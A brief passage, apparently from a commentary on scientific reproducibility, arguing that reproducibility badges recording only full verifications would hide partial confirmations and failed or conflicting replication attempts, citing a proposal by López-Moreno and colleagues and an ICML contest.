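A bigger weakness is that the badges would record only successes. López-Moreno and colleagues recommend that journals accept only full verifications, so a team that confirmed nine results out of ten would get nothing, and readers would not learn about the tenth. A paper without a badge could be one that nobody had tried to reproduce or one that several teams had tried and failed to reproduce. If teams reached conflicting results, as some did in the ICML contest, the paper could earn a badge from the successful team without readers learning that another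 team had failed.
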